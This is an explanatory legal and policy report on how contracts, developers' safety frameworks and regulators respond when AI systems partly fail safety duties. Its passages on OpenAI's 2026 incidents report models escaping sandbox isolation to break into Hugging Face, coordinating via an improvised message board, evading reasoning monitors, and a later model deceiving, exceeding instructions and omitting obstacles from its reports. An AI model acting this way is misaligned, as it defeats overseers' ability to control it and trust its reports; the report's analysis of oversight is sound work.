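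Suppose the hospital gives notice of the missing audit on 1 July. It can immediately suspend stage three or withhold the payment, which a customer under English law normally can't do unless the contract allows it. If a satisfactory audit arrives by 10 July, the contract continues. If nothing arrives by the end of 15 July, the hospital can end the contract without having to prove that the failure went to the root of it. The clause counts calendar days partly because the solicitor in the Eminence case made an expensive mistake in counting working days.

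Each kind of duty needs its own definition of a cure. The supplier cures a late audit by delivering it. An updated model cures wrong drug warnings only if it passes a retest, so Schedule A should state the number of trials and who runs them. Concealment has no cure period, because the supplier can't undo the weeks in which the hospital relied on false information.

Without the trigger for repeated failures, a supplier could miss every date, cure each failure on the thirteenth day and never face termination. The threshold of three failures is arbitrary, and the parties may disagree about whether the failures had the same cause. A rule that counted all failures, whatever their cause, would be easier to apply, but would penalise a supplier for three unrelated accidents. Minor failures that the supplier reports promptly are exempt, because counting them would give it a reason not to report them.

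The hospital can audit the supplier's records, but the supplier probably has no right to inspect tests run by the company whose model it uses. OpenAI's May 2025 terms, for example, offered customers a copy of its latest security audit on request, at most once a year. OpenAI treated the report as confidential, and the terms did not list a customer's own clients among the people who could see it. The hospital may therefore need a separate agreement with the model company, or may have to pay for tests of the finished assistant.

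Help after the contract ends is easy to forget while both sides are still friendly. The duty to report errors matters most to the hospital, because the discharge letters from the spring remain on file. If the model company has cut the supplier off, the supplier can't keep the assistant running for another 90 days, and the hospital will need a way to manage without it. AWS lets customers retrieve their data for 30 days after most terminations if they have paid, but not if AWS ended the contract because of the customer's breach. So the hospital should ask for regular copies of the logs while the contract is running.

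The wording of the termination letter can also affect whether the hospital is compensated. In a 2018 English case, the mobile network EE had ended its contract with the retailer Phones 4u under an express clause that did not require a breach. EE later claimed damages for losing the rest of the contract, but the High Court rejected the claim because EE had not relied on any breach in its letter. If the hospital wants to end its contract and be compensated for losing the rest of it, its letter should also say that it is accepting a repudiatory breach, provided it has good grounds for saying so.

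### Public buyers in the United States

If the hospital belonged to the US Department of Veterans Affairs, it could use termination for convenience to end its contract even if the supplier had met its obligations. The government would pay for the work done so far and the reasonable costs of the termination, but not for lost profit on the remaining work. Courts rarely interfere unless the government acted in bad faith. If the supplier had failed to meet its obligations, the hospital could instead use termination for default (called termination for cause in commercial contracts), and the supplier might have to pay the extra cost of a replacement.

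Under the usual federal terms for commercial services, the government can terminate a contract for cause if the contractor fails to give adequate assurance of future performance, on that ground alone. Officials normally have to send a notice and allow time to fix the problem first, unless the problem is late delivery. If the late audit counted as a late delivery, a federal hospital might be able to end the contract without allowing that time.

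Wrongly ending a contract for default costs the government much less than it cost Comfort Resources in the dispute over sand. If a court decides that the supplier was not in default, the law generally treats the termination as one for convenience, and the government pays on that basis. The supplier will often still dispute the default, because having one on its record can lose it later contracts.

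Federal agencies may also have to stop using an AI system under M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for agencies. The memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. It requires agencies to have pre-deployment testing, impact assessments, monitoring, staff training, human oversight and a route for appeals in place by April 2026. Agencies must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply.

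This works like a condition, so a single missing practice can be enough to require the agency to stop using a system, however well it performs. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The duty falls on the agency, not the supplier, so a federal hospital could have to switch off its assistant because its own staff had skipped the impact assessment, even though the supplier had done everything it promised and still expected payment. The hospital would then have to end the contract for convenience or finish the assessment quickly.

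The other memorandum, M-25-22, tells agencies to plan for this when they buy. Their contracts should cover continuing tests and monitoring, and should let them move their data to another supplier. A July 2025 executive order on political bias in language models called for contract terms that make the supplier pay for taking a model out of service if the agency ends the contract because the supplier did not fix a failure within a reasonable time. The same term could be useful for safety duties, although a small supplier might be unable to pay.

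### The Pentagon and Anthropic

OMB's rules for high-impact AI do not cover national security systems, and the largest dispute so far over the terms of an AI contract involved those systems. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first developer of its kind to put models on classified government networks. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, demanded "all lawful use" without those limits, and Anthropic declined.

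On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced on social media that they intended to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in their work for it. Ending only Anthropic's own contract would have left other contractors free to keep using Claude in military projects.

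The government argued that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, when a commander would not want to discover that it refused to work. Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its views on surveillance and weapons, in violation of its right to free speech. It also argued that officials had misused a national security law and bypassed the normal process for cancelling federal contracts, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

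Two courts reached different results under two statutes. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside a designation made under the narrower law, which requires a risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She ruled that openly enforcing a contract's usage limits did not fit that definition. She also found that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model.

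On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Judge Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. In his view, the law depends on what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the supplier's motive. Judge Henderson dissented because she did not think the law treated "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. The ruling let the government keep requiring contractors to stop using Claude in federal work, while Judge Lin's decision also remained in effect. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

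Anthropic insisted on limits that it regarded as safety measures, and the customer wanted to remove them, so this was not a partial failure in the sense of a missed safety duty. The majority's reading could affect other developers, since nearly all of them train their models to refuse some requests. But an ordinary refusal to help with malware would not be enough on its own, because the government would also have to make the other findings, including that no less intrusive measure was available. A limit written only into the contract might be harder to call manipulation, because it leaves the model unchanged. But Anthropic would then have had to trust the Pentagon to respect that limit on classified networks, where a supplier may have few ways to check.

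## What happens when developers miss their own safety commitments?

The developer usually decides for itself whether it has missed a commitment, what work to stop and when to start again. OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models more than once in 2026 and then cancelled a release, so a public promise can have effects even if it would be hard to enforce in court. But a developer can rewrite a promise before it has to keep it, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Many promises are also too vague for anyone to tell whether the developer has broken them.

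### What have developers promised to stop?

Most of the promises go back to an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, later joined by several others, promised to publish frontier safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the research group SaferAI, counts 12 companies that published a framework and six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that signed the commitments but have not published one. The commitments were voluntary, so nobody could penalise the six. DeepSeek and Alibaba also have no framework, but they never signed the commitments.

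The frameworks set different duties for different levels of danger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Meta does not release a model that reaches its "High" level, and stops developing one that reaches "Critical". Google DeepMind mostly uses a single threshold for each risk and lists measures that its response "may include".

SaferAI's researchers scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent. One criterion was whether a developer had a clear policy of pausing development until its safeguards were good enough. Eight companies scored 25 per cent or less on this, and the other four scored 50 per cent.

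| Developer | What it promised | Why it lost marks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To "halt further development" at the Critical level | No promise to withdraw a model already in use |
| Anthropic (May 2025 policy) | To pause training of more capable models, with withdrawal of a released model as a last resort | Weaker wording for decisions about deployment |
| Meta | To stop development if its safeguards fail | Applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario |
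| xAI | That it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | Optional, and only for risks that are "material and unjustifiable" |

xAI's wording looks much weaker than Meta's, and a stricter marker might have separated them. (The researchers accept that their scoring is partly subjective.) Meta's condition has the same weakness as a moving baseline for jailbreaks. If a competitor's model could enable the same catastrophe, Meta's would no longer be unique, and its duty to stop would disappear.

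The researchers scored "we will" higher than "we may consider", because outsiders can check a firm commitment more easily. They also found that no company had set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 per cent. The lack of such standards probably matters more than the low totals when judging a partial failure. If the hospital's contract allows two missed drug interactions in 1,000 test cases, anyone can see that five is too many. But if a framework only requires "sufficient" safeguards, the developer decides whether it has fallen short.

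The study graded only what developers' documents said, so a developer could score well and then ignore its own framework. xAI, for example, committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Grok 4's cybersecurity results also exceeded the thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and the final version, published in August, omitted those thresholds. Because they had appeared only in a draft, xAI had not strictly broken a promise, but the change made it harder for outsiders to hold the company to any limit.

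### Anthropic's promise to pause

The Anthropic policy that SaferAI scored no longer applies. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, removed the commitment to pause regardless of what other developers did. Whether Anthropic delays a model now depends partly on whether the company has a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped on their own, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The argument has some force, because one developer's pause does little to reduce the danger if another reaches the same capability two months later with worse safeguards. A promise that a company does not expect to keep is also worth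 little, and it may be better to withdraw it openly.

The older policy already had a similar exception. If a competitor had developed a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own model would then add little to the risk. SaferAI's researchers object that such clauses tie safety to what competitors do and could let standards fall across the industry. The new condition has the same kind of problem. If every leading developer adopted it, a developer would have to stop only if it had a clear lead, so none would have to stop in a close race.

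Anthropic can still pause without having promised to, and its later decision to move a training run from November to January suggests it sometimes will. But nobody outside the company could have counted on a pause in February, and no outsider had to agree to the change.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's models gained access to an Australian government portal in June 2026. During cybersecurity evaluations in July, some of the company's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

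The July breach may have been a very serious safety failure that did not break the main promises in OpenAI's public Preparedness Framework. The framework requires safeguards against severe harm before release for models at the High level, but requires them during development only for models at the Critical level. The model mainly responsible was for internal research and was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had placed at High. OpenAI was evaluating its models partly to find out what safeguards they needed, and it used weaker safeguards in the evaluations than in its released products.

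OpenAI's ordinary internal controls failed more plainly. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board, and also noticed forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled an outage in early July did not know about the board. The security team blocked one route and rebuilt the affected software, which repaired the visible damage, but OpenAI restarted the evaluations without understanding the cause. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet.

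OpenAI already had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but it did not run on these evaluations. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI began stopping the evaluations on 19 July and later quarantined the main model's weights. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company also paused runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

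OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, restarting it on 28 August after putting new safety and security requirements in place. These included stronger isolation from the internet and wider monitoring, which uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If the most serious type of alert goes off and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This is a sensible default, because staff don't have to prove that something is dangerous before stopping it.

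OpenAI's Astra model triggered a different rule in the same weeks, though it was not involved in the breach. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused any Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown, and quoted a White House official who said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

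Whether OpenAI fully kept its promise about Astra depends on how strictly one reads it. The company had committed to "halt further development" at the Critical level, but some Astra training continued. In its defence, OpenAI only suspected in August that Astra was Critical, and did not conclude that it was until 1 September. Its framework also did not yet specify how the company would respond to Critical capabilities, as a critic's post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had pointed out. OpenAI therefore had to work out many of the safeguards as it needed them. By the time it confirmed Astra's level, it had also concluded that those safeguards were good enough for release.

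SaferAI's study notes that OpenAI's leaders can make decisions under the framework without the company's safety committee, and that the board can reverse those decisions. The leaders, the committee and the board are all part of OpenAI.

About three weeks after the large training run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape its research systems, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found and tightened its network restrictions. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that work resumed on 1 October. It quotes OpenAI's assurance that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially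 exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out that they found a more difficult one.

An attempted break-out is much better evidence than a statement that the system is now secure, although OpenAI ran the test and judged the results itself. The company announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, had reported new weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes one weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

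It is debatable whether the September incident was a recurrence of the July one. The immediate causes differed, with unknown software flaws behind one and a configuration error behind the other. But in both cases a model got onto the internet when it should not have been able to, and OpenAI had tightened its isolation controls in between. A customer deciding whether to rely on those controls should probably treat the September incident as a recurrence.

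### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September, while the training pause was still in force, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its planned October update. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions. OpenAI's framework describes how a well-behaved model should act but sets no measurable pass mark, so nobody outside the company could tell how far GPT-6.1 had fallen short.

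The decision was also easier than ending a live service, because no customers depended on the model. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit but argues that a private company should not decide whether its own potentially dangerous product reaches the public. I find this hard to dispute in principle, but OpenAI had the test results, and an outside decision-maker would have needed a right to see them.

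OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had been dissatisfied with how well GPT-6.1 stayed within its authorisation and how it reported its work to users. The new model's safety report suggests that the reporting problem partly remained. In passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 did about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

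GPT-6.2 may still be much better than GPT-6.1, since OpenAI compared it with the older model. But without a published pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether the model improved enough or the company accepted a lower standard.

In some tests, GPT-6.2 was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning. That is worrying because OpenAI had relied on this monitoring when it restarted training in August. thezvi expects the monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters, although he concedes that for now monitors can still catch particular escape attempts if they see both the model's reasoning and its actions. If he is right, this monitoring may not be enough to justify another restart.

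### Who can enforce a public promise?

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads consumers about something likely to affect their choices. It has used this power against companies that broke voluntary promises. In 2011 it charged Facebook with deceiving users by breaking its privacy promises. Facebook settled, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

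The FTC usually can't fine a company for its first deceptive claim under its general powers. It must first obtain an order, and can then seek a penalty if the company violates that order. A developer that broke its safety framework might therefore face a large fine only after a second failure. The FTC would also have to show that the promise was likely to matter to customers, few of whom read safety frameworks. A company that says it "may" pause has also promised very little. The agency's current inquiry into AI developers could test how far these powers reach.

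Investors can sue if a company knowingly or recklessly misleads them about something important and they lose money as a result. Regulators can bring similar cases. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle US charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX. Such claims could become more common as AI developers sell shares to the public. Bloomberg reported in November that Anthropic was days away from its stock market debut and that OpenAI was postponing its own until next year.

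Courts often dismiss statements such as "safety is our priority" as too vague to mislead anyone, so a precise commitment is easier to sue over. Investors' interests also differ from the public's. If a failure injures outsiders without affecting the share price, shareholders have no loss to claim, and some may be more annoyed by a pause than by the risk that prompted it.

California's SB 53 is more direct. It allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, which must also cover models in internal use. According to SaferAI's study, it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The maximum fine is also small for a company like OpenAI, which is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, though a public finding that it had broken its own rules might harm it more than the fine.

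A law that punishes developers for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Meta's clear commitment to stop development creates more legal risk than xAI's statement that it may shut a system down, even though regulators should want other developers to copy Meta's. Setting minimum contents for every framework would reduce this problem. The EU's Code of Practice partly does this by specifying what its signatories' frameworks must cover.

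The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed with President Trump, is voluntary. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. But if an auditor found that a company had ignored its own controls, nobody would have the power under the accord to stop the model.

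## Which regulators can stop or restrict an AI system, and on what grounds?

In the European Union, national authorities can order an AI system off the market, and the European Commission can have a general-purpose model restricted or recalled. The United States has no regulator with a general power of this kind. California can fine developers that break certain safety duties, and New York will be able to from January 2027, but neither state's AI safety law lets it stop a model. Most of the bills in Congress that would allow a federal stop are meant for emergencies. (Export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, but Congress did not write those controls with missed safety duties in mind.)

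### How the EU moves from correction to recall

The EU AI Act treats an AI system, such as the hospital's assistant, separately from the general-purpose model it runs on. National market surveillance authorities supervise most systems, while the Commission supervises the models through its AI Office. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office also supervises most systems whose provider built the underlying model, which should include ChatGPT.

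The provider has to act before any regulator does. According to the European Commission's *Article 20*, part of its online guide to the Act, a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". "High-risk" is a legal category that includes many uses in medicine, hiring and policing. Even a minor breach, such as a missing page in the instructions, triggers this duty, although the appropriate response in that case is probably to add the page. If the system also endangers people, the provider must investigate the cause and tell the authorities.

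Under Article 79, a national authority evaluates an AI system when it has good reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The danger has to go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose, so a few harmless errors would not be enough. If the authority finds a breach of the Act, it orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days, or less if another EU product law sets a shorter limit. If the company does too little, the authority must restrict or ban the system in its own country. Other countries and the Commission then have three months to object. If none does, the measure counts as justified and the other national authorities must restrict the system too. If one objects, the Commission decides whether the measure is justified.

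For general-purpose models, *Article 93* lets the Commission request that a developer comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer that ignores such a request, by up to €600 million if the developer has €20 billion in annual sales.

| Article | Who acts | Finding required | Time to correct | What can follow |
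|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | The provider of a high-risk system | Reason to think that the system breaks the Act | None: the provider must act immediately | The provider corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls it |
| 79 | A national authority | The system presents a risk and breaks the Act | At most 15 working days | A provisional national restriction, ban or recall, which can spread across the EU |
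| 93 | The Commission | The measure is "necessary and appropriate"; an order to reduce a risk also needs a serious, substantiated concern about systemic risk | No fixed period | Compliance, risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model |
| 101 | The Commission | An intentional or negligent breach, including ignoring a measure under article 93 | None | A fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

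Under Article 93, the Commission needs a serious and substantiated concern, based on an evaluation, before it asks a developer to reduce a systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). Oddly, the clause on withdrawal and recall does not repeat that requirement, although recall is a much harsher measure. A court would probably still insist on strong evidence, because EU law requires authorities to act proportionately. *Recital 169*, part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, confirms that the EU's Court of Justice can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act.

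*Article 92* also lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model, either because the developer's information is not enough or to investigate a systemic risk. The office can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code. The hospital's supplier probably can't inspect the model company's tests itself. But it can complain to the Commission if it thinks the company has broken the Act, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains.

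A regulator can sometimes act even when a company has met all its duties. Springlex's *Article 82* (2024), a copy of the Act's original text, covers high-risk systems that meet every requirement but still present a risk. The authority must require the company to remove that risk. The Act also covers systems that may be safe but have faulty paperwork. If a provider has not registered its system or can't produce its technical documents, the authority sets a deadline and may restrict the system only if the breach persists. This is a sensible way to treat a partial failure, because the company gets time to fix the paperwork before it risks losing its market.

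### When do these powers start?

Many of the rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus delayed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Article 20*, as reproduced by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, gives the same dates for the duty to correct or recall a system.

Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Article 79* lists the grounds that an authority may give for a national measure, including the use of banned AI practices, failure to meet the high-risk requirements and failure to meet certain transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. Because the high-risk requirements are delayed, an authority has few breaches to find for now and must rely mainly on the bans and the transparency duties.

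One of the Act's bans, in force since 2 December 2026, prohibits systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover. The ban also covers general-purpose image generators if such images are a foreseeable, reproducible result and the provider has no reasonable safeguards. A provider that built a filter but let it stop working could therefore be running a prohibited system. If a national authority restricts a system for breaking a ban, other countries have only 30 days to object.

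Suppose a hospital in Dublin had bought the same assistant in 2026. If the assistant counts as a high-risk medical device, the high-risk rules start in August 2028, but they will not cover a system already on the market unless its design changes significantly. Replacing the underlying model might count as such a change, so an upgrade could bring the supplier under the rules. Systems meant for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 in any case. In the meantime, the hospital has a better chance of getting help from medical device regulators, who can already act against an unsafe device under their own law.

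### Commitments that the AI Office can reopen

The EU power best suited to staged safety commitments is probably the power to make a company's promises binding. If the AI Office investigates a system it supervises, the company can offer commitments. The office may accept them by formal decision and close the case. It may reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments, the facts change materially, or the company supplied incomplete or misleading information.

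A chatbot company might promise to add a monitor by March, have outsiders test it by June and publish the results by September. If it met the March deadline but missed the June one, the AI Office could reopen the case, fine the company for breaking its commitment, or impose a daily penalty until the test took place. The daily penalty can reach 5 per cent of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for a company with €20 billion in annual sales. The total penalty therefore grows with the length of the delay.

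The office "may" reopen the case, so it can also overlook a small delay. The Digital Omnibus does not require it to compare the missed step with the rest or estimate the chance of another miss, which a judge would do under Maple Flock. But the office must disclose its preliminary findings before formally declaring a breach, and the company can argue both points then. The Commission can make similar commitments binding on developers of the most capable models under article 93, although the article does not set out the same detailed rules for reopening a case.

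### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only the most capable models. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to five to 15 companies.

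A developer that signs the chapter must adopt a framework with tiers of systemic risk, criteria for deciding whether each risk is acceptable, and an outline of the safeguards each tier requires. It must run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points it can define by time, training computation, stage of development or number of users. It must fully assess the model before placing it on the EU market. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must add safeguards and reassess the model, and it may have to hold back or withdraw the model in the meantime.

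Developers had already written most of this into their own frameworks. The chapter also requires them to notify the AI Office of the framework, report how they applied it, and record every change with reasons. Anthropic could still drop a promise to pause, as it did in February 2026, but a regulator would see the explanation and could challenge it.

A signatory must make its first report of a serious incident within two days of learning that its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, within ten days for a death, and within 15 days for other serious harm. Under the chapter, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives a company less reason to withhold one.

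Breaking the Code is not an offence in itself. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must still meet the duties in the Act and find another way to show that it does. The Code's main weakness is that developers choose their own criteria for acceptable risk. A company with loose criteria may never fail its own test, and the AI Office would then have to show that the criteria were inadequate.

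### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission has used its new powers over general-purpose models to request information, but has not publicly ordered any developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that the office had asked Anthropic and OpenAI about security, outside testing and monitoring, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

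On 6 November the office sent both companies more specific questions about the models that had escaped their test environments. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and wanted to know how many there had been and which had happened in Europe. She also said the Commission could open investigations.

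A regulator that learns of incidents from newspapers can't judge well whether failures are recurring. It may know that a developer has had three failures, but not whether there were more or whether the three had the same cause. The November questions are therefore a reasonable start, though late for incidents that began in the spring and summer.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so some experts think it does not apply. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act can apply once a model breaks out of its test and affects the EU market. The official's reading makes practical sense, since starting in a laboratory did not make the attack any less dangerous to Hugging Face's systems. But a company facing a large fine could reasonably argue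 that lawmakers deliberately exempted testing.

The AI Office may also be too small. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The experts who drafted the Code wanted 200 for the whole team that applies the Act. An understaffed office is likely to concentrate on the worst incidents and may not respond to missed audits and late reports until something worse happens.

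### What American states can do

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power. A developer can break the law by ignoring its own framework, failing to publish a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or failing to report a critical safety incident. The state's attorney general must ask a court to impose the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million.

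SB 53 requires developers to report only some safety incidents. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. When a model deceives its developer to get around controls, the incident counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without physically injuring anyone, so OpenAI could argue that SB 53 did not require it to report the break-in.

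New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law, but it requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The higher maximum applies even if a later violation is unrelated to the first, so the law accounts for recurrence only crudely.

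California and New York both considered stronger laws than the ones they now have. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and let the attorney general seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state removed that ban before the law took effect. Both states' laws now mostly require developers to be open about safety, with a fine for failing to do so.

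A state can still try to stop an AI product under more general laws. Florida has asked a court for an injunction against OpenAI. State consumer protection laws commonly allow an attorney general to seek an injunction, and a judge can limit it to a single feature or group of users, so in principle it is a good remedy for a partial failure. But the state has to prove a breach of a law that was not written for AI, and litigation can last longer than the model stays on sale.

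### Could the FTC stop a model?

*OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws* (Patel, 2026) reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into AI risks. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the inquiry covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An inquiry only gathers information. To stop a product, the agency has to win a case or reach a settlement.

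The FTC can ask a federal court for an injunction, and it has already restricted one company's use of AI. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the company had not properly tested the system's accuracy or trained its staff, and that the system had wrongly flagged thousands of people. In a 2023 settlement, Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years. It also agreed to have safeguards for any similar system it used later, and to stop using that system if it could not control the risks.

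The FTC's action against Rite Aid looks a lot like a suspension followed by conditional reinstatement. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid had broken a 2010 order on data security. The case shows that American regulators can deal with specific missing safeguards without an AI statute, at least when a company has already harmed consumers.

The harm requirement makes it harder for the FTC to act against a developer that has missed a test. To call a practice unfair, the agency must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. A hospital assistant that gives 2,000 unsafe answers might meet this standard, although the supplier would point to the injuries the assistant prevented. A late audit almost certainly would not, but if the supplier had told customers that the audit was complete, the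 FTC could treat that false claim as deceptive.

### What would the federal proposals change?

Proposals to license AI developers predate the current bills. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that he would create an agency to license the most capable AI systems and revoke licences when necessary. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed safety standards for the most capable models, registration and reporting to keep regulators informed about developers' work, and enforcement powers that might include requiring a licence to deploy a model or even to develop one. Altman had changed his mind by 2025, when he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead.

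Most current proposals would let regulators stop a model but would not require a licence. The most direct is the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The bill would also require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down.

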